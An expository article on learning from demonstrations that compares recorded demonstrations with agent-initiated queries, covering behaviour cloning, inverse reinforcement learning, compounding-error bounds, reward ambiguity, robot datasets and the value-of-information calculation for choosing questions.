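# Learning from demonstrations the agent is given and demonstrations it asks for

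## What is the difference between being shown and asking?

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, is a way of building an agent, such as a household robot or a driving program, from examples of an expert doing the task. The expert is usually a person, though in many experiments it is a program. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in the university textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that showing a robot what to do can be easier or safer than programming it, writing its goal down as a formula, or letting it experiment. The learning is passive if someone records the examples and hands them to the agent, and active if the agent chooses what to ask the expert.

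In *PAIR*, Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded passive demonstrations, meaning that what the robot had or hadn't learned did not affect what the operator recorded. One operator used a pair of game controllers to steer a two-armed mobile robot through chores in a simulated home, approaching the dishwasher, picking up a plate, opening a door and pressing the buttons on a panel. Thirty times a second, the computer stored the robot's camera images, its body position and the command it received. A full chore lasted 130 seconds on average. The team collected 340 demonstrations, totaling 5.7 hours of footage, which took the operator about 100 hours of work, including failed and repeated attempts.

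Two control models that the team trained on the footage completed none of the 120 test runs. The better one managed 38% of the movements from place to place but failed every attempt to put an object down. Nobody tried the experiment with a robot that asks, so the result doesn't show whether asking would have helped, but it does show the kind of gap a robot might ask about.

Suppose the same robot could ask. It might stop in front of the dishwasher with a plate in its gripper and request help with the next move. Or, before starting any chore, it might show the operator a picture of a plate sliding out of the gripper above a tiled floor and ask what the operator would do. The operator could answer without first steering the robot through two minutes of routine, even if the plate never actually slips.

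### States, actions and rewards

Research on both kinds of learning mostly uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- A set of states. A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment: where the robot stands, how its joints are bent, whether the dishwasher door is open.
- A set of actions that the agent can take.
- A transition function, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
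- A reward function, R, which assigns a number to how good an outcome is.
- A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further off. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value; at 0.99, for about 90%.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value from a starting state is the discounted reward that it can expect to collect from there:

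V^π(s) = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward after one step, r₂ the reward after two, and so on. The agent's regret is the value of the expert's policy (or of the best possible one) minus the value of the policy that the agent has learned. Some papers call the same quantity policy loss.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. An agent relies on this property when it asks an expert about a state without giving the history that led to it. If the state contains everything that matters, the agent can expect a sensible answer. The assumption is less reliable in a real kitchen. Gammelli and colleagues distinguish the state from what the sensors measure, and a photograph of a jug may not show whether the jug is full. An expert who answers from the photograph may be answering about a different state from the one the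 robot will meet.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produces. For robots, the expert often does this by teleoperation, controlling the robot's body directly while a computer records. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, says the main advantage of teleoperation is that the data match what the robot can physically do, because they come from that robot. An agent can learn from demonstrations in two ways. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that seems to explain the expert's behaviour, then uses that reward to plan.

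The state distribution of a policy is how often each state occurs when that policy runs. A practised operator and a half-trained robot working in the same kitchen can have very different state distributions, because the operator seldom ends up holding a plate by its rim with the door in the way.

### The contrast that Cohn, Durfee and Singh drew

*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) describes an agent that acts alone when it is confident and turns to a human operator when it is not. The agent knows how the world responds to actions but doesn't know the operator's reward function, so it gives each candidate reward function a probability that only the operator's answers can change. In each question, called an action query, the agent asks "what action the operator would take if teleoperating the agent" in a particular state.

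The paper contrasts this agent with apprenticeship learning as Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng formulated it in 2004, in which an agent is given a teleoperated trajectory and has to generalise from it. This agent is responsible for requesting such information itself, and can even ask about future states "that may never be experienced". An extended abstract with the same title, which Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) presented at a conference in Taipei, repeats the point in nearly the same words.

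The agent asks ahead of time, when it cannot yet tell which states will occur, so some of its questions will turn out to concern states that never do. In one experiment, the agent had to learn an operator's preferences for driving on a busy motorway, and it asked all its questions before it entered the traffic. The authors suggested that the agent could show a person a state as a short simulated video clip or an annotated picture, but in these experiments a program that used the hidden reward function gave the answers. The experiments therefore did not test the authors' view that action queries are "arguably quite natural" for people to answer.

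### Three differences inside the contrast

Read quickly, the 2011 passage draws one line, between passive and active. It actually involves three separate matters, and other methods combine them differently.

One difference is who picks the states. When an operator steers a robot in a kitchen, the operator's habits and the kitchen's layout determine which states enter the data. When the agent asks, it can pick the states itself. Sometimes neither picks them. In DAgger, a well-known algorithm from 2011, a half-trained robot runs its own policy and the expert then says what it should have done at each point, so the robot's mistakes determine which states the expert sees.

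An action query returns a single action, while a demonstration request names a starting state and returns a whole trajectory. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) argue for requesting demonstrations in tasks such as driving, where actions follow one another fast, because a person will find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated snapshots. Whole demonstrations also suit the chores in the kitchen recordings, which average about 3,900 steps, each a bundle of motor commands that no operator could name on request. In the Michigan motorway experiment, by contrast, the only actions were to move left, move right or do nothing, and a person can pick one of those from a picture.

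Bajgar and colleagues point out that an action query is formally a trajectory of length one. When the learner asks for a longer trajectory, it chooses only the starting state, and the expert's actions and the environment determine the states that follow. A robot that needs a demonstration of step 90 has to find a starting state from which the expert is likely to pass through a state like the one at step 90.

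Being shown and asking also differ in whether the state has to occur at all. In *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) let the learner run its current policy in a simulator and ask the expert about some of the states it reaches. Those states need never occur outside the simulator. An action query can require even less, since a description that the expert understands is enough. A demonstration request requires more, because the expert must act from the named state and somebody has to create it, either in a simulator or physically, for example by balancing a plate on the edge of a rack. A hypothetical state is one that the agent is not in when it asks and may never reach. A simulated state is not necessarily hypothetical in this sense. Every state in the recordings by Pyo and colleagues was simulated, but the robot was in each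 of them while the operator chose the action.

Some agents can ask for demonstrations, but only for the state they are in. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009), Chernova and Veloso had an agent practise a task and, after each action, check how far its current state was from any state in its demonstrations and how confident its policy was about what to do next. If the state was close enough and the policy confident enough, the agent acted. Otherwise it paused and requested a demonstration of the right action. It kept observing while it waited, and if its surroundings changed so that its confidence returned, it carried on without the answer. The agent decides only whether to ask about its current state and never compares possible questions. Cohn and colleagues therefore left the method out of their comparison, since they wanted to select the best question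 from a whole space of them.

| What picks the states | What the learner decides | What the expert supplies | Must the agent be in the state? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | Nothing | A whole trajectory | Yes, while the expert steers | Pyo and colleagues |
| The learner's own behaviour | Nothing beyond its ordinary actions | An action for each state it reaches | Yes | DAgger |
| The learner's own behaviour, filtered by its doubts | Whether to ask about its current state | One action at a time | Yes | Chernova and Veloso |
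| The learner, from all possible states | Which state to ask about | One action, or a trajectory from that state | No for an action; for a trajectory, someone must set the state up | Cohn and colleagues; Bajgar and colleagues |

Some methods do not fit a single row of the table. Judah and colleagues built a learner that picks individual states, like the methods in the bottom row, but draws its candidates from its own simulated behaviour. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes methods that fit no row, in which the robot's behaviour leads into trouble and a watching human decides when to take control.

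Recent work still uses the methods in the middle rows. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines a querying strategy as a choice of the time steps at which to consult the expert, so the learner can ask only about states it passes through. *DISEIL* (2026) makes a similar point about a range of interactive methods, which use different scores to trigger a call for help but still start the demonstration from the state the robot has reached. Methods that let the learner ask about any state, as described in the 2011 Michigan work, remain less common in robotics.

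### Why the choice matters

Bajgar and colleagues tie the subject to computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial AI: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. On that view, whoever chooses the behaviour a machine observes also limits what it can learn about those preferences. Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons for letting the learner choose some of the demonstrations. Human time is scarce, and many of the risky situations where an agent most needs to be reliable may be rare in naturally occurring demonstrations.

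In current robot projects, recording demonstrations takes many hours of human work. According to the cost figures in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. The recordings used in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) include 531.7 hours of teleoperated robot data, covering just over a dozen household tasks. At 14 minutes per person-hour, collecting that data would take roughly 2,300 person-hours, though this is only a rough estimate because the two projects used different equipment. The operator in the simulated kitchen was slower still, needing more than 17 hours of work for each hour of demonstration kept.

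Dangerous or awkward situations are missing from demonstrations partly because they are rare and partly because people often delete the recordings. The *Miami Herald*, in *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), describes an operator at the data company Encord who can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He often spills, and he deletes those recordings. Pyo and colleagues likewise kept one successful run for each training chore. There is good reason to do this, since a robot that imitates a spill will spill. But a robot trained only on clean pours has no example of what a person does after a spill. An agent that can ask the expert about hypothetical states could ask what to do then, without anyone spilling anything. The question would still take some of the operator's attention, which is why Cohn and colleagues wanted an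 agent that can also decide not to ask when the effort of answering outweighs the benefit.

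## What can an agent learn from a demonstration it did not choose?

An agent can still learn from recordings with every spill deleted. Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning can both use them, but the two methods fail in different ways once the agent reaches states the expert never visited.

### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning trains a program to predict the expert's action from a recorded state, much as one would train it to label a photograph. It needs no reward function and no model of how actions change the world.

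Unlike a program that labels photographs, a robot running a learned policy affects its own next input. If it swings a plate too far to the left, it may reach a state that appears nowhere in the recordings. Dean Pomerleau met this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from a human driver. The driver never strayed far from the path, so the network had no examples of how to get back to it.

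*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect of such errors. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

The bound grows with T² because of what can happen after the first mistake. Until then, the policy has stayed in states like the expert's, so its chance of making a mistake at any step is about ε. Afterwards it may be in an unfamiliar state, where its training puts no limit on how badly it does, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step. A mistake at step 1 can therefore add T to the total loss, a mistake at step 2 can add T − 1, and so on. Multiplying each by ε and summing gives εT(T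 + 1)/2, roughly half of T²ε. The bound is higher because the mistakes might cluster near the start, where they can add the most loss.

The table below gives the expected number of bad steps in a single run when ε = 0.001, or one error in a thousand steps.

| Steps in the task | If the agent recovers at once | If it never recovers | The bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
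| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If the agent cannot recover from a mistake, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the damage. At the same error rate, a policy would have about a 2% chance of finishing one of the 3,900-step kitchen chores described earlier without a mistake.

That is a worst case, and a robot can usually recover from a small slip in a kitchen, such as its gripper drifting a centimetre. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of T. They also prove a milder bound, uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When an expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the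 loss grows only in proportion to T. For this bound, however, ε has to be the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, and a fixed recording has no expert actions for many of those. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the same intuition for the square, an "inability to get back on track", though newer analyses, such as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), have revised the account of how task length matters.

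### Inferring what the expert wanted

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that an agent should aim to copy the demonstration in a task like motorway driving, because the traffic is different every time. They could drive, but they did not think they could write down a reward function for driving well. Their method infers a reward function from a demonstration.

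The designer begins by listing features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe whatever might matter about a state. For a car, they might record whether it has just hit something and which lane it is in. The method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s), or w · φ(s) for short.

The designer knows the features φ but not the weights w, whose sizes add up to at most 1. The next ingredient is a policy's feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature that an agent following the policy can expect to accumulate:

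μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w · μ(π). If two policies spend equal discounted time in every lane and hit the same number of cars, they have the same value, whether collisions raise the expert's reward or lower it. An agent that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore matches the expert's performance, even if it never learns the weights.

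The algorithm looks for such a policy in a loop:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations too.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance τ, stop.
4. Otherwise, treat those weights as the reward and compute the best policy for them. Add it to the list and return to step 2.

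Each pass picks out something that the expert does better than any policy on the list, and then adds a policy that is good at it. When the loop ends, a person can choose a policy from the list. Alternatively, the agent can draw one at random at the start of each run, with the odds set so that the mixture's feature expectations lie within τ of the expert's. For the true weights w*, the difference in value then satisfies

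|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ τ

The true weights affect this inequality only through their length, which is at most 1. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may not recover the expert's reward function, and that the guarantee does not require it to. The guarantee does require that the agent can plan, either with a known transition function or in a simulator. If the expert's reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the listed features, the possible loss grows with the mismatch.

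One author then drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style meant avoiding collisions and preferring the right-hand lane, and the "nasty" style meant hitting as many cars as possible. The program learned from 1,200 recorded states per style, and its policies drove in recognisably the same styles. In the nice style, the human driver spent 59.8% of the discounted time in the right-hand lane and the learned policy spent 60.4%. The learned nasty policy collided slightly more often than the human driver. After 30 rounds of the loop, a person picked each policy by looking at the candidates, so the good match partly reflects human judgement.

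The driving experiment used 15 features and one demonstration per style. For 15 features, the paper's formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations as sufficient to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss of no more than a tenth of the largest possible total reward. That number is always enough, and easier cases can need far fewer.

In a second test, on a 128-by-128 grid, Abbeel and Ng compared reward inference with a crude form of copying, in which the program repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. Reward inference came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while copying needed far more. Much of the difference comes from the features, which divided the grid into 64 blocks with one weight each, so whatever the program learned about one square applied to the other 255 in its block.

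Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when the outcome of every action is certain, a standard form of reward inference is equivalent to behaviour cloning restricted to policies that at least one candidate reward would produce. In that case, reward inference adds only the designer's assumption about which rewards are plausible.

### What the path leaves open

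In the last of the five driving styles, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The program gave the left-hand lane a weight of −0.28 and the right-hand lane −0.51, but the driver had entered neither, so nothing in the recording shows that one was nearly twice as bad as the other. It also gave collisions a slightly positive weight. The learned policy still drove down the middle lane, as the driver had.

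Many other weights would have explained the demonstration equally well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that even a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes all actions equally good.

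A small grid shows why this can matter. A robot starts at the middle left and has to reach the middle right. It can move up, down, left or right, and γ is 0.9. The number in each square is the reward for entering it. Two squares have two numbers, the first for reward function R₁ and the second for R₂.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | −10 or 0 | 0 |
| Middle | start | 0 | 10 (goal) |
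| Bottom | 0 | 0 or −10 | 0 |

Under R₁ there is a hazard, perhaps a wet floor, just above the path, and under R₂ it is just below. The expert goes straight across in two moves, which is the best route under both functions and is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The recording therefore fits both functions equally well, and a Bayesian learner that began with equal belief in each would not change its beliefs after seeing it.

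Now someone leaves a chair in the centre square, so the robot has to go round.

| Route | Value under R₁ | Value under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across (as recorded) | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Round the top | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| Round the bottom | 6.6 | −1.5 |

If the robot guesses wrong, it loses 8.1, as much as the whole recorded run was worth. Behaviour cloning gives it no better basis for a choice, because the expert's only recorded action in the starting square was to move right. The guarantee from feature matching no longer holds either, because no policy can reproduce the expert's path with the chair in the way.

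The expert may have stayed out of the top centre square because it was bad, or may simply have had no reason to enter it because it was out of the way. Recording a thousand more crossings would not show the agent which is true, because the expert would go straight across every time. The agent would need to see what the expert did when something blocked the path, or watch an expert who set out to teach and made a detour to point out the hazard.

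Amin, Jiang and Singh's *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains when this ambiguity does harm. It splits a person's reward into a part specific to the task and a part that the person brings to every task, such as staying healthy or keeping the law. Behaviour in one task always fits infinitely many versions of the second part. If the task never changes, the agent can keep doing well by copying the first demonstration. In a new task, it may act on the wrong version. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a car for parallel parking, and the car parks successfully but boxes in its neighbours.

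Some of the ambiguity would remain even if the agent knew the expert's whole policy. One can assign each state an arbitrary number and, at every step, add to the reward the discounted number of the state the agent enters minus the number of the state it leaves. Over a long run these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they don't change any decision. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), economists proved in 2002 that if the expert usually but not always takes the better action, and one knows how often it would choose each action in every state, this is essentially the only ambiguity left. This ambiguity does no harm while the transition function stays the same. The ambiguity about the two hazards in the grid is of a different kind, because the recording doesn't show what the expert would do in most of the squares.

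An agent learns even less from a demonstration if it cannot tell what would have happened had the expert acted differently. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) considers an agent that has only recordings of an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. The paper examines which reward functions are certain to explain what the expert did, wherever the untried actions would have led. In every state the expert visited, such a function must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. If an alternative had a higher immediate reward, then for all the agent knows it might have led to the same next state, in which case the expert should have taken it.

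This rules out some ordinary explanations. A person may accept a small inconvenience now for a larger benefit later, for instance by setting down a plate to open the dishwasher. If the agent has only recordings of the expert, it cannot be certain that a reward function with this structure fits them. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that reward inference from such data is closer to behaviour cloning and inherits its limitations. If an untried action leads somewhere different, knowing where it leads is enough to restore this kind of explanation for that action. The agent can learn this from other people's runs or its own experiments, without asking the expert.

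### What a recording does well

These gaps need not matter if the agent stays where the expert went. In the grid, the expert's path covers three of the nine squares, and on an ordinary day the agent needs only those three. Asking about the other six would use up six answers without helping it cross the room. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) makes the general point that expert behaviour occupies a small region of all possible states and actions, so data that cover everything can be redundant.

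Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. With n demonstrations, the gap between the expert's distribution of trajectories and the learner's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The proof does not require the demonstrations to cover the whole state space. But it only concerns imitation in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, so it doesn't help with the chair.

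Recording demonstrations is also simple. The expert does the job, and nobody has to build a program that invents questions or put a half-trained robot in front of a person. Sometimes recorded data is the only option. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital, which cannot run new experiments on past patients and has to learn from the records on file. If those records don't include a state that a better policy would pass through, they contain no information about what to do there. Lazzati and colleagues likewise call it far from realistic to assume that a learner can question its expert about any state. They are surely right about most existing datasets, because the expert is no longer available to answer questions.

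### Robots trained on large recordings

A bigger and more varied recording leaves fewer states out, and robotics companies are now investing heavily in this approach. Xiaomi (2026) trained its robot model on 100,000 hours of handling tasks, recorded with devices that need no robot, and then on a smaller set that included more than 7,200 hours of robot data from real homes. Xiaomi found that the model's error in predicting actions on held-out recordings fell steadily as the data grew. That error is related to ε and is measured in states that people reached. The T² argument concerns the states that the robot reaches, so only running the robot can show how much the improvement helps.

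In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the robotics team at Toyota Research Institute (TRI LBM Team, 2025) trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations collected through teleoperation, hand-held devices and simulation. The team then ran 1,800 real-world trials, in which the judges did not know which policy controlled the robot, and many more trials in simulation. It tested each policy under conditions like those in the demonstrations and again under deliberately changed ones.

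Success fell on most tasks when the conditions changed, but broad training reduced the drop. On 16 simulated tasks from the training data, the team compared a policy trained broadly and then tuned to each task with one trained on that task alone. The broadly trained policy was clearly better on 3 of the tasks in familiar conditions and on 10 in changed ones. The extra recordings seem to have helped most when conditions differed from those in the task's own demonstrations. Some failures remained even in familiar conditions, where the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 runs of a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down.

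The robot company Figure tested an even larger change of scene, running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where nobody had collected data beforehand, as 爱范儿 reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), compared with 9% for a policy with the same hardware and task data but without the broad pretraining. The report does not give the share of pretraining data that came from teleoperation, so the result is better evidence for varied data than for any one recording method.

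*Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) provides the clearest numbers on teleoperation. It tested a robot hand with objects on a moving belt, using a two-billion-parameter model and 1,000 demonstrations from an operator wearing a sensor glove. Under the conditions in which the demonstrations were recorded, the robot succeeded in all 24 trials. It succeeded in 17 of 26 trials with red lighting, a faster belt, unfamiliar objects or all three together.

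The robot handled unfamiliar objects in only 3 of 9 trials, compared with 8 of 8 under red light and 6 of 8 with the faster belt. The same model trained on 100 demonstrations had handled unfamiliar objects in 4 of 9. Ten times as much teleoperation raised its score from 14 to 24 in familiar conditions and from 2 to 6 on the faster belt, but did not improve it on unfamiliar objects. A smaller model, with 500 million parameters, trained on 100 real demonstrations and 1,500 simulated ones, handled them in 6 of 9. With only nine trials each, these differences could easily be luck, but they are consistent with the grid example, where more recordings of the same crossing add little information about the neighbouring squares.

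## How can an agent calculate what a question is worth?

An agent that lacks information about the squares beside its path could ask about any of them, but few operators will answer hundreds of questions. Cohn and colleagues therefore had their agent calculate what each possible question is worth. The agent compares the reward it expects if it acts on its present beliefs with the reward it expects, on average, after hearing the answer. The question is worth the difference. Decision theorists had defined this quantity, the value of information, by the 1960s. The 2011 paper computes it for action queries, where the agent has to infer what the expert wants from an action.

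### Two routes through a building

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a building. It can take the corridor, which its operator is content with, for a reward of 6, or it can cut through a workshop. The shortcut is worth 10 if the operator likes it and −10 if the operator objects to robots among the machines. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the operator liking the shortcut.

Without asking, the robot expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 from the workshop, so it takes the corridor and gets 6. If it can first ask which way the operator would steer it, and the operator always answers truthfully, then with probability 0.6 the answer is the workshop and the robot collects 10. Otherwise it keeps to the corridor and collects 6. The average is 8.4, so the question is worth 8.4 − 6 = 2.4.

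An operator who names the wrong route one time in ten is less useful. The robot hears "workshop" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. After hearing it, the robot should be about 93% sure that the operator likes the short cut, since 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93.

| Operator | Answer | Chance of this answer | Chance that the operator likes the short cut, given the answer | Value of the old plan | Value of the best plan now | Gain |
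|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Workshop | 0.60 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Always right | Corridor | 0.40 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time | Workshop | 0.58 | 0.93 | 6 | 8.62 | 2.62 |
| Right 90% of the time | Corridor | 0.42 | 0.14 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Multiplying each gain by the probability of its answer gives an expected gain of 2.4 for the reliable operator and 1.52 for the other. The answer "corridor" adds nothing in either case, because the robot would have taken the corridor anyway. A question has value only if some answer would change the agent's plan.

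The robot could also ask where to park afterwards. The operator prefers one of two charging points by 0.2, and the robot has no idea which. It gains 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0.2 if it asks a truthful operator, so the question is worth 0.1. That is a twenty-fourth of what the workshop question is worth, even though the robot would learn slightly more from the answer. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for the 50/50 question about charging points and 0.97 bits for the 60/40 question about the workshop.

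### From an action to a reward function

In the full method, the agent assigns a probability to each reward function on a finite list of candidates, and it assumes that the expert shares its model of how the world works. For each candidate *r*, it computes Q*(s, a, r), the discounted reward it would expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterward.

It also needs a model of how the expert answers. Cohn and colleagues took theirs from Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who had used it to learn from recorded behaviour. The expert names action *a* with probability

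P(a | s, r) = exp(αQ*(s, a, r)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all the actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number α sets how far the agent trusts the expert. At α = 0 the answers are random, and as α grows the expert almost always names the best action.

This formula also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Suppose α is about 0.55, so that an operator who likes the workshop names it 90% of the time. The two routes differ by 10 − 6 = 4 for this operator and by 16 for an operator who objects, who would name the workshop only about once in 6,500 answers. The robot can then trust the answer "workshop" almost completely, and the question is worth 2.16 instead of the 1.52 that a flat error rate of 10% gives. Real people may not err in this pattern, because someone who misreads a picture of the state can make a serious mistake as easily as a minor one.

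After hearing the answer, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, a) = P(a | s, r) × P(r) / P(a | s)

After the expert answers, the agent raises the probability of the candidate reward functions that made the answer likely and lowers the probability of the rest. For several answers, it multiplies their probabilities together. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the expert follows one fixed policy, so the expert's action in a state doesn't depend on what came before. Because each candidate reward function covers every state, an answer about one state can change the agent's beliefs about many others.

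### Expected Myopic Gain

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, had introduced the calculation for questions about rewards and about where actions lead. The 2011 paper adapted it to action queries. For each state that the agent could ask about, it goes through these steps:

1. Take each action that the expert might name, and compute the probability of that answer and the beliefs that the agent would hold after hearing it.
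2. Find the best policy under those updated beliefs.
3. Compute what that policy is worth from the agent's current state, and subtract what the old policy is worth. Use the updated beliefs for both.
4. Average the differences, weighting each one by the probability of the answer.

In symbols, if π is the policy that the agent would follow now and π_a is the one that it would follow after hearing answer *a*, then

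Gain(a) = E[V^π_a(s_now) | a] − E[V^π(s_now) | a]

EMG(s) = Σ_a P(a | s) × Gain(a)

The agent asks about the state with the highest EMG.

In step 3, the old policy must be evaluated under the new beliefs because an answer can lower the value the agent expects. Suppose the delivery robot was 90% sure that its operator liked the workshop, so it planned to go that way and expected 8. If a truthful operator then answers "corridor", the robot expects only 6. That is 2 less than before, but the robot now knows the workshop route is worth −10, so the gain from changing routes is 16. Cohn's doctoral thesis, *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (2016), uses a shorter formula, the average value after the answer minus the value before it. This formula gives the wrong gain for individual answers but the same value for the question overall, because the updated beliefs average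 out to the original ones. The robot's question is worth 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 by the longer formula and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 8 = 1.6 by the shorter one.

Step 2 looks forbidding, since the agent needs the one policy that does best on average across perhaps thousands of reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it can average the reward functions first and then plan once, for the average. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in the different states, and the weight on each state is the discounted number of visits that the policy can expect to make there. Those visits depend on the transition function, which the agent knows, and are the same whatever the rewards are. If w(s, π) stands for the list of weights, then

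E[V^π(s)] = E[w(s, π) · R] = w(s, π) · E[R]

In the small grid with the chair in the centre, for example, a hazard worth −10 is either above or below the path, with equal probability, so the average reward function puts −5 in both places. Under that function, going round the top is worth −4.05 + 6.56, or about 2.5. This is also the average of the route's values under the two separate functions, −1.5 and 6.6. Going round the bottom is worth the same. If the expert says which way to go, the robot can get 6.6 instead of about 2.5, so the question is worth about 4.

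The agent has to average the rewards themselves, which isn't always the same as averaging the numbers that describe them. If a goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a room, its average position is the middle, where the goal can't be, whereas averaging the rewards puts half the goal's reward at each end. The shortcut also requires the agent to know how the world responds to its actions. If it were unsure of that too, planning for the average world would generally be only an approximation.

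Even with the shortcut, the agent must solve a new planning problem for every possible answer to every possible question. In a world with 441 states and four actions, it must solve 1,764 planning problems before it asks anything. It can compute the best policy for each candidate reward function in advance and store the results, but as Cohn points out, the average of several candidates is usually not one of the candidates, so the stored solutions don't cover it.

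### What "myopic" leaves out

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues prove that the calculation gives the best choice for an agent that asks exactly one question, immediately, and learns nothing afterwards. They call the gain myopic because of these conditions. An agent that looked further ahead would have to plan over every sequence of questions, answers and actions, which is intractable in all but the simplest problems.

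A myopic agent can value a question too highly because it ignores what it would have found out anyway. In the 2010 paper's test world, a tree with seven states, the agent asked about the probabilities of its moves. It calculated that its best question was worth 0.0212, and over many simulated worlds the question gained 0.0202. When the agent also received one random piece of information for free after asking, the question added only 0.0164. With two free pieces, it added 0.0121, though the agent would still have valued it at 0.0212.

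The error can also go the other way, because some questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the short cut passes through two rooms, and the operator objects to robots in each room with probability one half. The route is worth 10 if the operator objects to neither room and −10 otherwise. If the robot learns that the first room is fine, the chance that both are fine rises from a quarter to a half. The short cut is then worth 0 on average, which is still less than the corridor's 6. Each question alone is therefore worth nothing, and a myopic agent would never ask either. With both answers, however, the robot expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, a gain of 1 over the corridor.

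Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found both patterns in a more realistic task, planning door-to-door rides for two vehicles. They scored each fact the planner had not been given by the loss that even the safest plan risks without it, on a scale where 1 stands for a plan that cannot be carried out. The fact that one vehicle had to be back by ten o'clock scored 0.353 for a planner given only the written records, but 0.007 for one also given all the other missing facts. A rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes scored 0 for the first planner and 0.141 for the second.

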